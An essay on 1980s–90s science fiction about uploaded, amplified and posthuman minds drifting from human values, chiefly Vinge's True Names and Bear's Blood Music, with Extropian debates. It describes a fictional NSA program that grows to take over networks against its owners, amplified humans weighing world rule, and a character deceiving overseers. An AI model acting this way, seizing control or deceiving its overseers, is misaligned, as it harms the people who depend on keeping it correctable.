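# Uploaded and posthuman minds that drift from human values in the fiction of the 1980s and 1990s

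## The stories, their readers and the question they raised

In the 1980s and 1990s a handful of science fiction writers explored what human minds might come to want if they lived on as computer software, or if machines or biology made them far more capable. The main ones were the mathematician Vernor Vinge of San Diego State University, the American novelist Greg Bear and the Australian writer Greg Egan. In their fiction, a mind that began as human, or that grew out of human material, often ends up caring about different things from the person it came from. Some of their readers were transhumanists, people who favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits, and a number of them hoped to become such minds themselves.

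### Uploads, amplified minds and posthumans

An upload is a mind run as software from a scan of a human brain. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, describes three steps. First, a scan records the brain in enough detail, perhaps by passing thin slices of tissue under powerful microscopes. Technicians then use the scan to reconstruct the network of nerve cells and combine it with mathematical models of how each type of cell behaves. Finally, a large computer runs the result. If the procedure works, the original mind, with its memory and personality, exists as software in a robot body or a virtual world. The cell models are essential because, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a wiring diagram gives the number of connections between two cells but not the strength or delay of each connection or the electrical properties of the cells.

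Researchers have so far built only basic models of worm and fruit fly brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no method had yet recorded any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons and single electrical spikes. The largest brain map to date is of a male fruit fly, which Google Research announced in *A connectomics milestone* in September 2026. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put the emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

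Zanichelli and colleagues call a model of a brain a simulation if it matches the brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Uploading aims at emulation. If it succeeds, the software reproduces whatever made a person fear heights or love a sister, so the upload initially wants what the person wanted. The definition doesn't cover what happens after that.

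The economist Robin Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that people could upload a mind without understanding it, just as a programmer can port a program to a new machine without knowing how it works. Early uploads would therefore have motives that nobody yet knew how to change, except crudely, with the equivalent of drugs or torture.

An amplified mind is a human mind that machines or biology have made more capable, with no deliberate change to what it wants. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, called this route Intelligence Amplification, or IA. His examples began with a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation, who he thought could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. More advanced forms included better networks and direct links between nerves and silicon. He expected IA to be easier than building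 an artificial intelligence from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. A person can be amplified while keeping the brain they were born with, or uploaded without becoming any cleverer.

A posthuman is a mind descended from humans but changed so far that it no longer counts as human in ability or form. In *The Extropian Principles*, the philosopher Max More (1996) described posthumans as persons of unprecedented capacity, potentially immortal and "self-programming". Self-programming matters most here because it lets a mind deliberately alter its own personality and motives.

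A mind's motives include drives and values. A drive is a standing source of motivation, such as curiosity, fear, boredom or attachment. Values are what a mind cares about and would defend on reflection. Someone who does dull committee work for a cause they believe in is acting on a value despite boredom, which is a drive. Value drift is change over time in a mind's values, away from those of its human original. Hanson used "values" more broadly, for "all preferences, desires, moral convictions, etc.", so his forecasts about values also cover drives.

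### The transhumanists and the Extropians

Bostrom writes that during the 1970s and 1980s, enthusiasts for life extension, space colonies and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) mostly kept to separate groups. The Extropians did much to bring them together. More, who had moved to California from Britain, and a friend who wrote as Tom Morrow founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, coining the name as the opposite of entropy. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, puts the first print run at 50 copies. A mailing list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. The magazine had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved onto the web in 1997.

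The mailing list probably mattered more than the magazine. Bostrom remembers such lists as very uneven in quality, but thinks their best conversations about future technology were well ahead of anything in print. He names Hanson, Anders Sandberg, Hal Finney and Alexander Chislenko among the more thoughtful regulars. Hanson's *Extropy* article on uploads grew partly out of discussions on the list. In it he thanks More, Finney and Vinge for comments on earlier drafts, so by 1994 one of the novelists, Vinge, was in direct touch with his transhumanist readers.

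Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel was a neutral observer. Bostrom co-founded a rival organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, in 1998 to make the movement more academically respectable. Goertzel wrote as a critic, and as a friend of Chislenko, who had killed himself the year Goertzel was writing. Both describe the group's politics as strongly libertarian, and More's text supports this. He wrote that Extropians choose their values reflectively, take responsibility for their experiments on themselves, and resist any state that tries to impose its judgment of what is safe. On this view, the person becoming posthuman decides what their posthuman self should want.

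Fiction had a recognised place in the movement. More's *Principles* end with a reading list that mixes novels, including *True Names* and *Quarantine*, with works on economics, cryonics and nanotechnology. More warned that listing a book did not imply full agreement between it and the *Principles*. The *Mind Uploading Home Page*, which Joe Strout ran in the same years, said that science fiction authors had begun to illustrate how uploading would change society, and invited visitors to explore the science behind the stories.

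### The expectation that human motives would survive

Many transhumanists expected a mind that grew out of a human one to keep human motives. It is hard to establish how many expected this, or how firmly, because they tend to assume it in their writings without arguing for it. The assumption appears in what seems to be the first use of the word transhumanism, by the biologist Julian Huxley in 1957, which Bostrom quotes as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". More took Nietzsche's Übermensch as a model for the ideal Extropian and promised, as Goertzel quotes him, that this being would "exude benevolence". Goertzel found the promise hard to reconcile with the attitude of the roboticist Hans Moravec, an Extropian hero, who had told an interviewer in 1993 that people would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket.

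Hanson did give a reason, at least for people who add machines to themselves. He argued that if we understand the brain poorly, we cannot modify it much, so we would remain "basically the same sort of people with the same sort of motivations" inside, whatever we attached to the outside. Hanson accepted that this argument holds only while we lack that understanding. He thought that people might one day learn enough to modify minds substantially, and he declined to forecast beyond that point.

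Vinge had hoped that amplification would be a clearly safer way to reach what he called the Singularity, the point at which intelligence greater than ours drives progress and our forecasts stop working. In the best outcome he could picture, humans would become their own successors, and the memory of their roots would temper any injustice. But when he reviewed his proposals, he was no longer sure they were safe. Evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, he wrote, and a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". His objection challenges anyone who finds the survival of human motives reassuring, because the old drives are what make the amplified person dangerous.

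Hanson had a different worry about uploads. He expected their values to shift quickly even if no individual upload changed its mind. Uploads can copy themselves, and those who would agree to the most copies are the ones willing to work for very low wages and able to find a hard life worth living. Before long, copies of a few unusual people would make up most of the population. From then on, the pace of change would depend on how fast values can drift within a single mind, through age or extreme circumstances. This kind of selection needs many minds and a labour market. The novels mostly concern what happens within one mind, or within a community that has chosen its values, and Hanson's argument does not settle those cases.

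By the end of the decade, some members of the mailing list openly disputed the expectation. In July 1999 a member who wrote as den Otter proposed that a large group of people should upload at the same time. He reasoned that if they kept the key parts of their personalities, the altruists among them would protect the rest of humanity, and that if they changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than if an artificial intelligence had come first. In *Re: IA vs. AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) replied that change beyond recognition was much more likely. He argued that human minds are messy and cope badly with changes to their architecture, so he would trust an artificial intelligence more than an upload, even an upload of himself. This was an engineering judgment without experimental evidence, and den Otter had no better support for his confidence that a personality might survive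 intact.

### Four kinds of change

Arguments like this one become muddled when "changing beyond recognition" means several things at once. A mind may gain ability, change its values, stop being the same person, or become impossible for anyone else to understand. Any of these can happen without the other three.

Speed is the simplest case of a gain in ability alone. Vinge called a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of doggy living. A faster mind may still behave differently without any change in its values, so changed behaviour is poor evidence of changed values. Hanson points out that interest rates would seem smaller to an accelerated upload, because a year's interest would take subjective centuries to arrive. Saving would therefore look less attractive to it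 even if its values stayed the same, and an observer might well conclude that it had become less prudent.

People's values can change without technology. A woman who loses her religion at fifty does not become more intelligent as a result. Her friends still understand her, and nobody thinks she has become a different person.

Whether a person survives uploading is a separate question from whether the upload keeps their values. Suppose a perfect scan destroys the brain and starts an upload with the same abilities and values. Den Otter thought such a scan useless to the individual, since the result would be a copy and he would be dead. Strout (1997), in *The Issue of Personal Identity*, treated sameness as a matter of degree: two duplicates share a history up to the moment of copying, then grow less alike as fast as anyone grows away from their younger self. Neither view makes survival depend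 on whether the upload's values are intact.

The two correspondents of 1999 cared about opposite things. Den Otter wanted to preserve the person. He was ready for dramatic changes of personality, as he had already outgrown the child he was at five, provided that he stayed conscious and reasonably in control throughout. Yudkowsky wanted his ultimate goals served, by himself or by something else. In a further *Re: IA vs. AI* message that August, he wrote that he did not insist on personal continuity with superhuman minds, because none of those goals required it. An essay on Goertzel's website, *Liberating Minds from Brains*, shows how easily the two issues are confused. It describes how uploads might wire themselves into calculators and music synthesisers, edit out bad memories and merge their knowledge with that of a wife or friend, and then raises the question of whether you would still be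 you. These changes affect abilities, memories and experiences, and an upload could make all of them and still care about exactly what it cared about before.

Whether a mind is intelligible depends on the observer as much as on the mind. A couple who have talked in private shorthand for forty years can be hard for a visitor to follow, though neither has grown cleverer or wants anything new. Vinge reported that writers of technically careful science fiction increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not write convincingly about minds greater than their own. That difficulty limits what a writer can describe, but it is not evidence that such minds have stopped caring about what we care about.

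Vinge's best-known question on the subject combines several of these. He argued that a mind that lives for thousands of years has to grow, or it will come to resemble a repeating tape loop. He then asked how much "fellow-feeling" it could still have for the mind it started as once it had grown far enough. Vinge gave no argument that this growth, which is a gain in ability, must destroy fellow-feeling, which belongs to drives and values. A novelist who writes about such a mind has to decide what changed in it, who or what changed it, and whether the mind approved.

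### The main works in order of publication

Vinge's novella and both versions of Bear's story came out before the first issue of *Extropy*, so neither author could have been responding to the Extropians. All five of Egan's works came out after that issue.

- 1981: *True Names*, a novella by Vinge, concerns people whom a computer network makes vastly more capable.
- 1983 and 1985: *Blood Music*, a magazine story that Bear expanded into a novel, concerns intelligent cells that a scientist engineers from his own blood.
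- 1990: "Axiomatic", a short story by Egan, concerns brain implants that install a conviction.
- 1992: *Quarantine*, a novel by Egan, takes up implanted loyalty.
- 1994: *Permutation City*, a novel by Egan, concerns uploads that can rewrite their own interests.
- 1997: *Diaspora*, a novel by Egan, concerns whole societies of software minds and the values they choose to keep.
- 1997: "Reasons to Be Cheerful", a story by Egan, concerns a man who has to decide what will give him pleasure.

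Other writers of the period explored related themes. Bruce Sterling's *Schismatrix* (1985) follows human factions that remake themselves through genetics or machinery. Hanson cited Charles Platt's *The Silicon Man* (1991) as a fictional account of uploading.

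## Greater intelligence with the same motives in True Names

Amplifying intelligence is the mildest change a writer can make to a human mind, because it doesn't directly alter the person's motives. If those motives change anyway, the cause must be the extra intelligence or the power that comes with it. In *True Names*, Vinge amplifies two computer hackers for what seems to be less than an hour, then follows them over the next ten weeks.

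### The amplified chimpanzee and the rejected sequel

Vinge first wrote about enhanced intelligence in "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee named Norman Simmons that John W. Campbell published in *Analog* in 1966. Surgery and a radio link to a database have given Norman roughly human intelligence, and a mistake also gives him access to the US government's main databank. He escapes and heads for Canada, but becomes an ordinary animal again when he strays out of radio range. The officials in charge decide not to try the treatment on a person, who might use it to conquer the world, but then learn that the Soviet Union plans to try it on one of its leaders.

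According to the Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), earlier cyborg stories mostly gave people stronger bodies or made them doubt who they were, while Vinge tried to imagine better thinking. Four decades later, he recalled that he had simply extrapolated a technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

Vinge tried to write the obvious next story, about the first amplified human, but the editor, Campbell, turned him down. In a newsgroup post, *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, Sullivan (2005) gives Campbell's reply as "You can't tell this story, and neither can anyone else," and treats the rejection as the root of Vinge's later ideas about the Singularity. Campbell doubted that anyone could write the story, but Sullivan allows that people far cleverer than us "might still have human motivations" even if no novelist could portray their thoughts.

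In *True Names*, Vinge avoided the difficulty of describing an amplified mind by keeping the amplification brief and telling the story through a man who can hardly remember afterwards what it was like.

### Two people with the run of the world's computers

Roger Pollack writes interactive novels in northern California. He is also Mr. Slippery, a "warlock" on the Other Plane, an imaginary landscape through which skilled users perceive the world's computer networks. Electrodes on his scalp supply a few cues, and his imagination fills in the swamps and castles. Warlocks hide their legal names, or "true names", because anyone who learns one can blackmail or kill its owner. The US Department of Welfare has learned Pollack's true name and forces him to hunt the Mailman, a warlock who takes hours or days to answer messages and seems to be quietly taking over governments. Pollack's ally is Erythrina,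 whom he has known for a year but never met in person.

Pollack and Erythrina expand their minds in stages. After Pollack checks that it will not disrupt air traffic control or hospital life support, they use federal passwords to borrow computing power from several hundred users. Then they take spare processors across North America. The incoming data hurts Pollack, and he thinks it may kill him, until Erythrina tells him to make the computers sort it before it reaches him, much as parts of the brain do for the senses. After that he can follow the phone calls, cheques and flights of more than three hundred million people. His former self now seems to him like "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". Once they have added the military networks and much of Europe and Asia, no government can match them.

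Pollack's aims hardly change throughout. He wants to find the Mailman, stay alive and avoid hurting people. When the government sends helicopter gunships to destroy his house, he alters their orders so that they bomb an empty stretch of the Pacific. When it sends infantry who ignore outside orders, he feeds them false maps and keeps them walking in circles. Vinge does show him thinking more coldly at times. Pollack compares the officials attacking him to insects and then to puppies, and reflects that he will sooner or later need "a more permanent solution" for the soldiers, though he never has to find one.

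The enemy they meet in the network appears as a warlock called DON.MAC. It points out that the three of them now control nearly all the connected computers on Earth and proposes that they rule together. It adds that the government will kill anyone who has been this dangerous, so Pollack can't safely go back. He thinks this makes "perfect and chilling sense".

After Pollack and Erythrina destroy DON.MAC, Erythrina says in a frightened voice that they could still rule. Pollack objects that many people would have to die. She has already run simulations in which they have to destroy four to six major cities, possibly more, then recruit a secret police, and end up worse than the government they replaced. Neither of them can do it. They take one last minute to enjoy what they are, then give up their powers one at a time, which feels to Pollack like a lobotomy.

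This refusal is the best evidence in the novella that human motives survive amplification. It goes against their interests, since DON.MAC's warning about the government was sound, and either of them could have made the same objection the day before. Their greater intelligence let them estimate how many cities were at stake, but they refused because of scruples they already had.

Pollack's fight to save his own body is weaker evidence that his motives have stayed the same. His amplified mind will die if a laser hits the house, so it has a selfish reason to protect the man it came from, whether or not it feels anything for him. He has also had little time to change. In the middle of the battle, DON.MAC says Pollack has depended on his new powers for a thousand seconds, about seventeen minutes. People do sometimes change their values that quickly, but such a short period shows little about whether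 his would last.

A reader's essay on the website SciFi Mind observes that Pollack and Erythrina feel permanently changed once the war is over. They do, and Pollack feels like a husk, but he is grieving for lost abilities. He still writes novels, still wants to protect his friends in the Coven, the warlocks' club, and refuses to give the government their true names even though it could imprison or kill him.

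### A program that did what its designers intended

The Mailman turns out to be software. Erythrina explains that about ten years earlier a team at the National Security Agency tried to automate the protection of government computer systems. They wrote a kernel, a small core program, that would run inside larger systems and slowly gain power and awareness regardless of the operators' policies or mistakes. Managers cancelled the project because it ran slowly, used enormous amounts of storage and threatened their positions, but somebody left a copy running.

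The copy grew with the networks around it. It needed hours of computing for every few seconds of conscious thought, so the Mailman never answered promptly. In several years it accumulated only fifteen or twenty hours of human-like awareness. Its quick reactions came from unconscious tools such as DON.MAC. Vinge cited *True Names* in the 1993 essay for this idea of a mind that can run on weak hardware by thinking slowly.

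By Erythrina's account, the program had kept its original purpose. It was "only doing what he had been designed to do", which was to protect the system from everyone, including its owners. The disaster came from a bad specification and careless maintenance.

*True Names* gives less support to the idea of value drift than any of the later works by Bear and Egan. The program that nearly conquers the world has kept its original goal, and the two people who could then conquer it choose not to. They remain recognisable throughout; they flirt, panic and tease each other, and when Pollack agrees to seize spare processors across North America, he says "let's pig it".

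Pollack's motives stay recognisable even when he can no longer understand his amplified mind. Back in his body, he cannot reconstruct what he was thinking, and feels like a fish trying to imagine what a man in an aeroplane feels. Yet he remembers well enough what he refused to do in that state and why.

### Reasons to doubt that Erythrina is safe

Erythrina refuses to rule because she calculates that a takeover would destroy cities and require a secret police. If she could gain the same power without bloodshed, she would lose that objection without any change in her values, and by the end of the story she has found a way to do so.

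The government cannot check the motives of either of them, so its distrust is reasonable. Virginia, the officer who supervises Pollack, has learned all her life that power corrupts, and she can hardly believe that he turned it down. Her department lets the pair live because it has no other experts and fears that the Mailman or something like it may return. It allows only one of them on the Other Plane at a time, to keep them from conspiring there and to keep the other available as a weapon.

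Pollack, who has shared the whole experience, trusts Erythrina little more than the government does. While they are giving up their powers, he notices that she is taking longer than she needs to, and it occurs to him that one person could rule as easily as two. He tries to fight his way back but is already too weak. Then she gives up her powers too, and he concludes with relief that she is the person he always thought she was. He is only partly right, because she had been using the delay to study the Mailman's remains without telling him.

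Ten weeks later a fellow warlock, the Slimey Limey, warns Pollack that something like the Mailman is still active and says its style reminds him of Erythrina. Pollack travels to her home in Providence with a pistol in his pocket. On the way he worries about what power has done to her and about what she was like to begin with. He pictures her as a recluse whose body wastes away while she lives in the network, a spider with all humanity in its web.

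If amplification leaves motives unchanged, it is reasonable to worry about who is amplified, because the outcome depends on their motives. In *True Names*, the amplified elite has two members. Vinge reported a similar objection in 1993 from one of his informal reviewers, who pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite".

Erythrina is Debby Charteris, an old woman who once designed military software and has had a stroke. Her attention wanders badly, so on the Other Plane she uses a program that keeps a thirty-second backup of her mind. When it detects a lapse, it forces her attention back and reloads her short-term memory. During a bad lapse, it fills in for her for several seconds. Pollack had mistaken those moments for poor connections. Software has therefore been standing in for part of her since before the war, without Pollack noticing any change in her character.

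She then tells him that she has adapted the Mailman's kernel to take in any personality, and that she transfers a little more of herself each time she enters the network. The kernel is growing into "a true Erythrina, who is also truly me". She expects to carry on after her body dies, at first as slowly as the Mailman did and eventually on faster processors of her own design. The intended result is the same as that of uploading, though this is not uploading in the strict sense because nobody scans her brain.

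She presents this as survival, with no new motives, but there are reasons to doubt her. Pollack has only Erythrina's word for the Mailman's origin and the nature of the new kernel. In the same conversation she admits that she lied to him a few minutes earlier, while she feeds the government's microphones a fake tearful conversation. Before the war she had already discovered another warlock's true name and was secretly reading everything he sent, so her lies suggest that she is still the same person, but they give less reason to think she is good.

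The kernel is more troubling, because its designers gave it a tendency to grow and the job of defending the system against all comers. Erythrina says that she has adapted it to hold a personality, but not whether it still has that job. If it does, she may be moving into a program with a drive of its own, and might come to feel that drive as hers. She also believes the Mailman murdered the real DON.MAC, stole the pattern of his personality and used it to build the guard that fought them. She insists that the guard was not conscious, so it does not count as a human mind with altered motives. But the Mailman had already made a copy of someone's manner serve purposes that the person never chose, and the Limey had recognised the new presence only by its manner.

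Pollack could probably still stop Erythrina, and she waits for his verdict. He smiles and thinks of a slow-moving guardian angel. He believes every race must pass through a few years or decades in which its future depends on "the goodwill of one or two persons", and he thanks God that it is Erythrina and not the Mailman. He bases his verdict on their friendship and her conduct during one crisis. The story ends by mentioning the millennia to follow, in which she will still exist, but does not describe what she will be like.

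### The mind that looks back

Vinge discussed those millennia twelve years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. His question about fellow-feeling rests on a four-step argument, which he meant to apply even in the best future he could imagine, where nobody has to die.

1. A mind that stays at the same capacity cannot go on for ever, because after a few thousand years it will be repeating itself.
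2. A mind that is to live indefinitely must therefore grow.
3. If it keeps growing, it will in time become vastly greater than the mind it started as.
4. When it looks back from there, it may have little fellow-feeling for its original.

This leads to value drift only if a mind that feels little for its original also stops caring about what the original cared about. Vinge does not state this fifth step.

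Vinge held the first step firmly. In the *Wired* interview *Singular Visionary* (2010), he said his dream in life was to be much smarter and live forever, and added that, spelled out precisely, this might sound like many people's idea of Hell. A lifespan of ten thousand years would seem strange to ask for to someone limited to human capacity, since humans lack the depth to use it. A mind that forgot its past or enjoyed repetition might disagree. Anyone who accepts the first step can easily accept the second and third.

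The fourth is the weak one, and Vinge put it as a question. He then offers some reassurance by saying that the later being would certainly be "everything the original was, but so much vastly more". If so, it still contains the old affections. But a mind can remember an affection without still feeling it. A woman of forty may remember exactly how much she loved a stuffed rabbit when she was four and feel only amusement, even though nobody has altered her mind.

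Vinge compared the growth of such a mind to two biological theories. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith speculated that life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals, and eventually no longer needed it. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued that organisms advance by combining, as when bacteria began living inside larger cells, where their descendants still supply the energy. If a growing mind follows Margulis's pattern, the original human survives as a working part with some influence over the whole, whereas under Cairns-Smith's the human eventually becomes unnecessary.

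Vinge does not choose between them. His list of what need never be lost includes knowledge, memory and thought, but not love or loyalty.

*True Names* shows a mind growing but ends before the fourth step. It comes closest when Pollack's former self seems to him like an insect in a cathedral, but his enlarged mind is then only seconds old and still needs his body to live. For the rest of the novella, a small mind is instead trying to remember a large one. Only Erythrina could ever look back as the essay describes, after ages of growth and with no further use for Debby Charteris's body. Vinge ends the story while Debby is still sitting on her sofa in Providence, holding Pollack's hand.

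## Minds made from human cells that want something else in Blood Music

The intelligent cells in Greg Bear's *Blood Music* carry a man's genes and develop in his bloodstream, but they have never wanted what he wants. In the novel, a mind can grow out of human material without inheriting any human motives. The Mailman in *True Names* is close to the reverse, since it has no human ancestry but keeps the purpose its designers gave it.

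It makes sense that the intelligent cells in Greg Bear's *Blood Music* don't share human motives, even though they come from a human body. A person's fear of death or love for a sister depends on how the nerve cells in the brain connect to each other. A white blood cell carries the genes that help to build a brain, but it never uses them to build one. Doctors took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour in 1951, and laboratories still grow their descendants, but nobody supposes that the cultures want anything Lacks wanted. An upload, by contrast, contains no human cells but starts out with the person's motives.

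### How Vergil Ulam's blood learned to think

In Bear's *Blood Music*, Vergil Ulam is a gifted, careless researcher at Genetron, a Californian company that combines protein circuits with silicon to make medical chips. He scribbles his private hopes on a whiteboard: the world's tiniest machines, "little surgeons" to fight tumours, and computers with human capacity. He works on them in secret for two years. He alters introns, stretches of DNA that don't code for proteins, so that a cell can use them as memory and learn by adding new segments. The cell can pass on what it has learned by making proteins that other cells read, releasing RNA for them to absorb, or transferring a piece of the DNA itself.

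Vergil's first successes are bacteria, each potentially as intelligent as a mouse. Their colonies grow lines and districts that look like aerial maps of Paris, and he suspects that they have become simple societies. He thinks of them as his children. When his boss gives him two hours to destroy his experiments, he burns the bacteria over a gas flame, sick with guilt, but can't bring himself to destroy the more advanced cultures, made from his own lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. He injects himself with these to get them out of the building. He hopes to recover them later, but after two weeks he still has no laboratory and it is too late (Hawley, 2019, *Blood Music by Greg Bear*).

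The whiteboard lists jobs for the cells, but Vergil gives them only the ability to learn and communicate. Unlike the Mailman, which started with a goal, the cells have no instructions about what to do with that ability.

The novel calls the cells noocytes, from the Greek word for mind. They improve Vergil's eyesight, rebuild his spine and change his metabolism. These repairs are poor evidence of goodwill, since the cells also benefit from a healthier host. Kirkus Reviews, in its 1985 review, described them as redirecting his metabolism "to their own ends". At first they don't know that he is a person or that anything exists outside him. Then they cross the blood-brain barrier, discover that there is a world beyond his body, and begin to speak words inside his head. He hears their activity as a kind of music.

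They therefore learn about human motives by studying a brain from within. They can understand a motive this way without having it, just as a historian can understand exactly why a crusader wanted Jerusalem without wanting to go there.

The noocytes soon leak out through Vergil's skin, and a handshake is enough to spread them. They quickly turn almost everyone in North America into brown sheets of living tissue that lie across the landscape, linked with the plants, animals and buildings.

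### What the colony wants, and what it does with dissent

The noocytes most obviously want to expand. They spread from the blood to the brain, then to other bodies, and then across a continent. Their expansion looks more like a drive than a value, because they tell one of their hosts that they can postpone changing him for only so long. They are also intensely curious and constantly communicate with each other. They respect the people they regard as their creators, and they go to great trouble to talk to some of the humans they have not yet absorbed.

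Antibodies kill any cell that resists orders from central control. Vergil, who can hear the cells by this stage, says that it's "not just a dictatorship" and that they effectively have more freedom than people do, because they "vary so differently". He doesn't explain this clearly, but he may mean that a colony can experiment a great deal because it can copy whatever one cell learns into thousands of others, and so loses little if that cell dies.

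An ordinary human immune system also kills the body's own cells when they malfunction, and a body that fails to remove them may die of cancer. Nobody calls this tyranny, because a normal cell has no interests of its own. But Bear gives each noocyte an intellect comparable to a person's, which makes killing a rebellious one seem much more like an execution.

*Blood Music* only partly fits the subject of changing human motives, because the noocytes make the changes, usually without asking, whereas the uploads in *Permutation City* edit their own drives. Afterwards the colony is what has values, in the sense that it cares about some outcomes and acts to bring them about. Its value drift is hard to measure because it has no obvious human original. If Vergil is the original, the colony never held his values and can't have drifted from them. If the originals are the millions of people it absorbed,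 measuring drift means finding out how much of each person's values survives, which Bear discusses at length, and how much those values influence what the colony does, which he says very little about.

### The magazine story and the novel

The first version of "Blood Music" appeared in *Analog* in June 1983 and won both the Hugo and the Nebula award for best novelette. Classics of Science Fiction's *Group Read 27* (2022) placed it joint third on the site's citation-based list of classic short stories. Its narrator, Edward Milligan, is a doctor and an old friend of Vergil's. He sees what Vergil is becoming and kills him to prevent an epidemic, but is already carrying the cells himself. By the end, Milligan and his wife are growing together into a single mass, and he expects the cells to fill the planet with thought.

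Milligan reports at the end that his hatred and fear have gone. This calm moment may be the most frightening in the story, because the cells now have access to his brain. He may have understood something, or the cells may have sedated him. Bear ends the story without showing whether anyone lives on inside the colony in a form they would recognise.

In *Blood Music*, a reader who posts as Thomcat (2025) calls the short story "basically genetic science body horror" and notes that its seemingly final ending comes less than halfway through the 1985 novel. Glenn (2019), in *Diamond Age 75 (6)*, also describes a horror story that turns into a "post-apocalyptic dreamscape". The novel keeps the killing and the epidemic, then adds new characters and a view from inside the colony. The noocytes record the memories and personalities of the people they absorb, so in Hawley's summary, no one really dies.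 They can also temporarily rebuild some of these people and let them speak.

Kirkus Reviews thought the original story splendid but found that the additions only managed "to dilute and obscure" it. The Bactra Review's *Bloom*, which discusses a later novel in which devouring spores turn out to contain billions of living people, called this sort of revelation formulaic and gave "Blood Music" as an example. If the twist is a genre convention, its appearance in a novel is little evidence of what such a colony would really do.

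Bear's premise gives this some support, since cells that store what they learn in DNA and pass it around could plausibly store what they find in a brain. But storing a person's mind wouldn't oblige the cells to bring it to life or take its wishes into account.

### Michael Bernard, Suzy McKenzie and consent

Two characters talk at length with the noocytes before changing. They make good test cases because the cells can reach into one character's brain but, for most of the book, apparently not the other's.

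Michael Bernard is a famous expert on the brain and artificial intelligence who advises Genetron. When he realises he carries the noocytes, he flies to Germany and shuts himself in an isolation laboratory in Wiesbaden. The cells put off transforming him because they could not join another colony from a sealed room, and they talk to him instead. They tell him they have already encoded parts of him "into many teams for processing" and offer to encode his personality as well. Bernard says he is afraid they will steal his soul from inside. They reply, "Your SOUL is already encoded," and he eventually joins them willingly.

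Bernard understands the offer better than almost anyone could, and the cells tell him plainly what they intend. He also approves of the change by the values he holds when he agrees to it. But the cells have been at work in his brain throughout the discussion and could have altered those values. The novel doesn't establish that they did, and Bernard could not easily find out, because a skilful adjustment might feel to him just like being convinced.

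How Bernard came to change his mind matters more than whether he would have agreed before he was infected, given the same information. The latter test is too strict, because a man who dreads having children may be delighted when he has one, and his earlier dread doesn't prove that anybody tampered with him. Bernard can examine an argument and reject it, but he can't do that with a chemical change in his own neurons. In his case, the argument and the chemical change would come from the same cells.

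He also has little choice. The alternative to agreeing is to stay in one room for the rest of his life, while protesters demand that he be killed before the infection spreads through Europe. The cells have warned him that they can't wait indefinitely. If refusing would only have delayed the change, his agreement does little to justify it, even if every thought that led him to agree was his own.

Suzy McKenzie is a young woman in Brooklyn with an intellectual disability. The noocytes absorb her family and nearly everyone else in the city but leave her as she is, because they have not yet worked out her unusual blood chemistry. She wonders whether they are keeping her like an "animal in a zoo". They have to persuade her from outside, so they rebuild members of her family. These copies take great effort to make and last only a short time. They assure Suzy that she can choose, and that she has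 nothing to lose but her loneliness. Later her own reflection steps out of a mirror and takes her hand so that she will not be alone when she changes, and she too agrees.

Suzy's consent is better than Bernard's in one respect, because her thoughts are her own for as long as the noocytes can't overcome her blood. That may change, since they presumably have to solve that problem before they can change her, and from then on she is as exposed as he was. Her consent is worse in other ways, because she has trouble following what is happening and the arguments come from people she loves, or from things that look and talk like them. She has been lonely for most of her life, but the noocytes have also just removed nearly everyone she knew. If a man burns down his neighbour's house and then offers her a room, she may be right to take it, but her acceptance doesn't prove that he treated her well.

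Hawley notes in the noocytes' favour that they respect the decision of various people who resist transformation. This is evidence that they have scruples, since they could presumably overpower a few stragglers. But they converted most of a continent before they offered anyone a choice, and they spared Suzy at first because they did not know how to change her.

### Catastrophe or ascent

Critics disagree about whether the ending is a good outcome. Daniel Dinello, who wrote *Technophobia!*, sees it as a catastrophe. In a passage quoted by Sententia (2007), he says the novel takes the horror of self-replicating intelligent machines to its extreme, "the termination of the natural world". Sententia adds that most commentators on science fiction read the novel as a story of technology run amok. The passages that best support this reading are in the middle of the book: the brown sheets, the death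 penalty for disobedient cells, Bernard's fear for his soul, and Suzy alone in an emptied New York.

Sententia disagrees with that majority, arguing that the colony could be a desirable next step in evolution and that readers should weigh "the loss of selfishness" against the loss of individuality. In the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Bear, Greg*, John Clute calls the events "an ultimately benign Pandemic". According to another entry in the encyclopedia, the book turns a seeming global disaster "inside-out". Martin Lewis, reviewing the book for *SF Site* in 2002, went further and called the noocytes "genuinely better than humans".

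These readers can point to the scene in which Bernard enters the noocytes' shared mental world, the Thought Universe, and meets Vergil, or a likeness that the cells have built from what they kept of him. "We can be whatever we wish", this Vergil says, and adds that no lack of knowledge or experience will limit them. Suzy's relatives similarly promise an end to loneliness. The critic Darko Suvin called the book a "naive fairytale" that catered to the wish that our loved ones should not be dead.

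In the last part of the novel, Gogarty, a British physicist who visits Bernard, argues that minds help to fix the laws of nature by observing them. Humans were too few to have much effect, but the noocytes number more than a billion trillion, and the universe can no longer adjust to so much thought in one place. To avoid disaster, they shrink out of ordinary matter, leaving the unchanged humans in "a gentle kind of chaos". Anthony Campbell (2002), in *Blood Music*, interpreted this as the Omega Point, the final union of minds that the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin predicted. Clute accepts a comparison with Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End*, which also ends with humanity's successors joining a greater mind.

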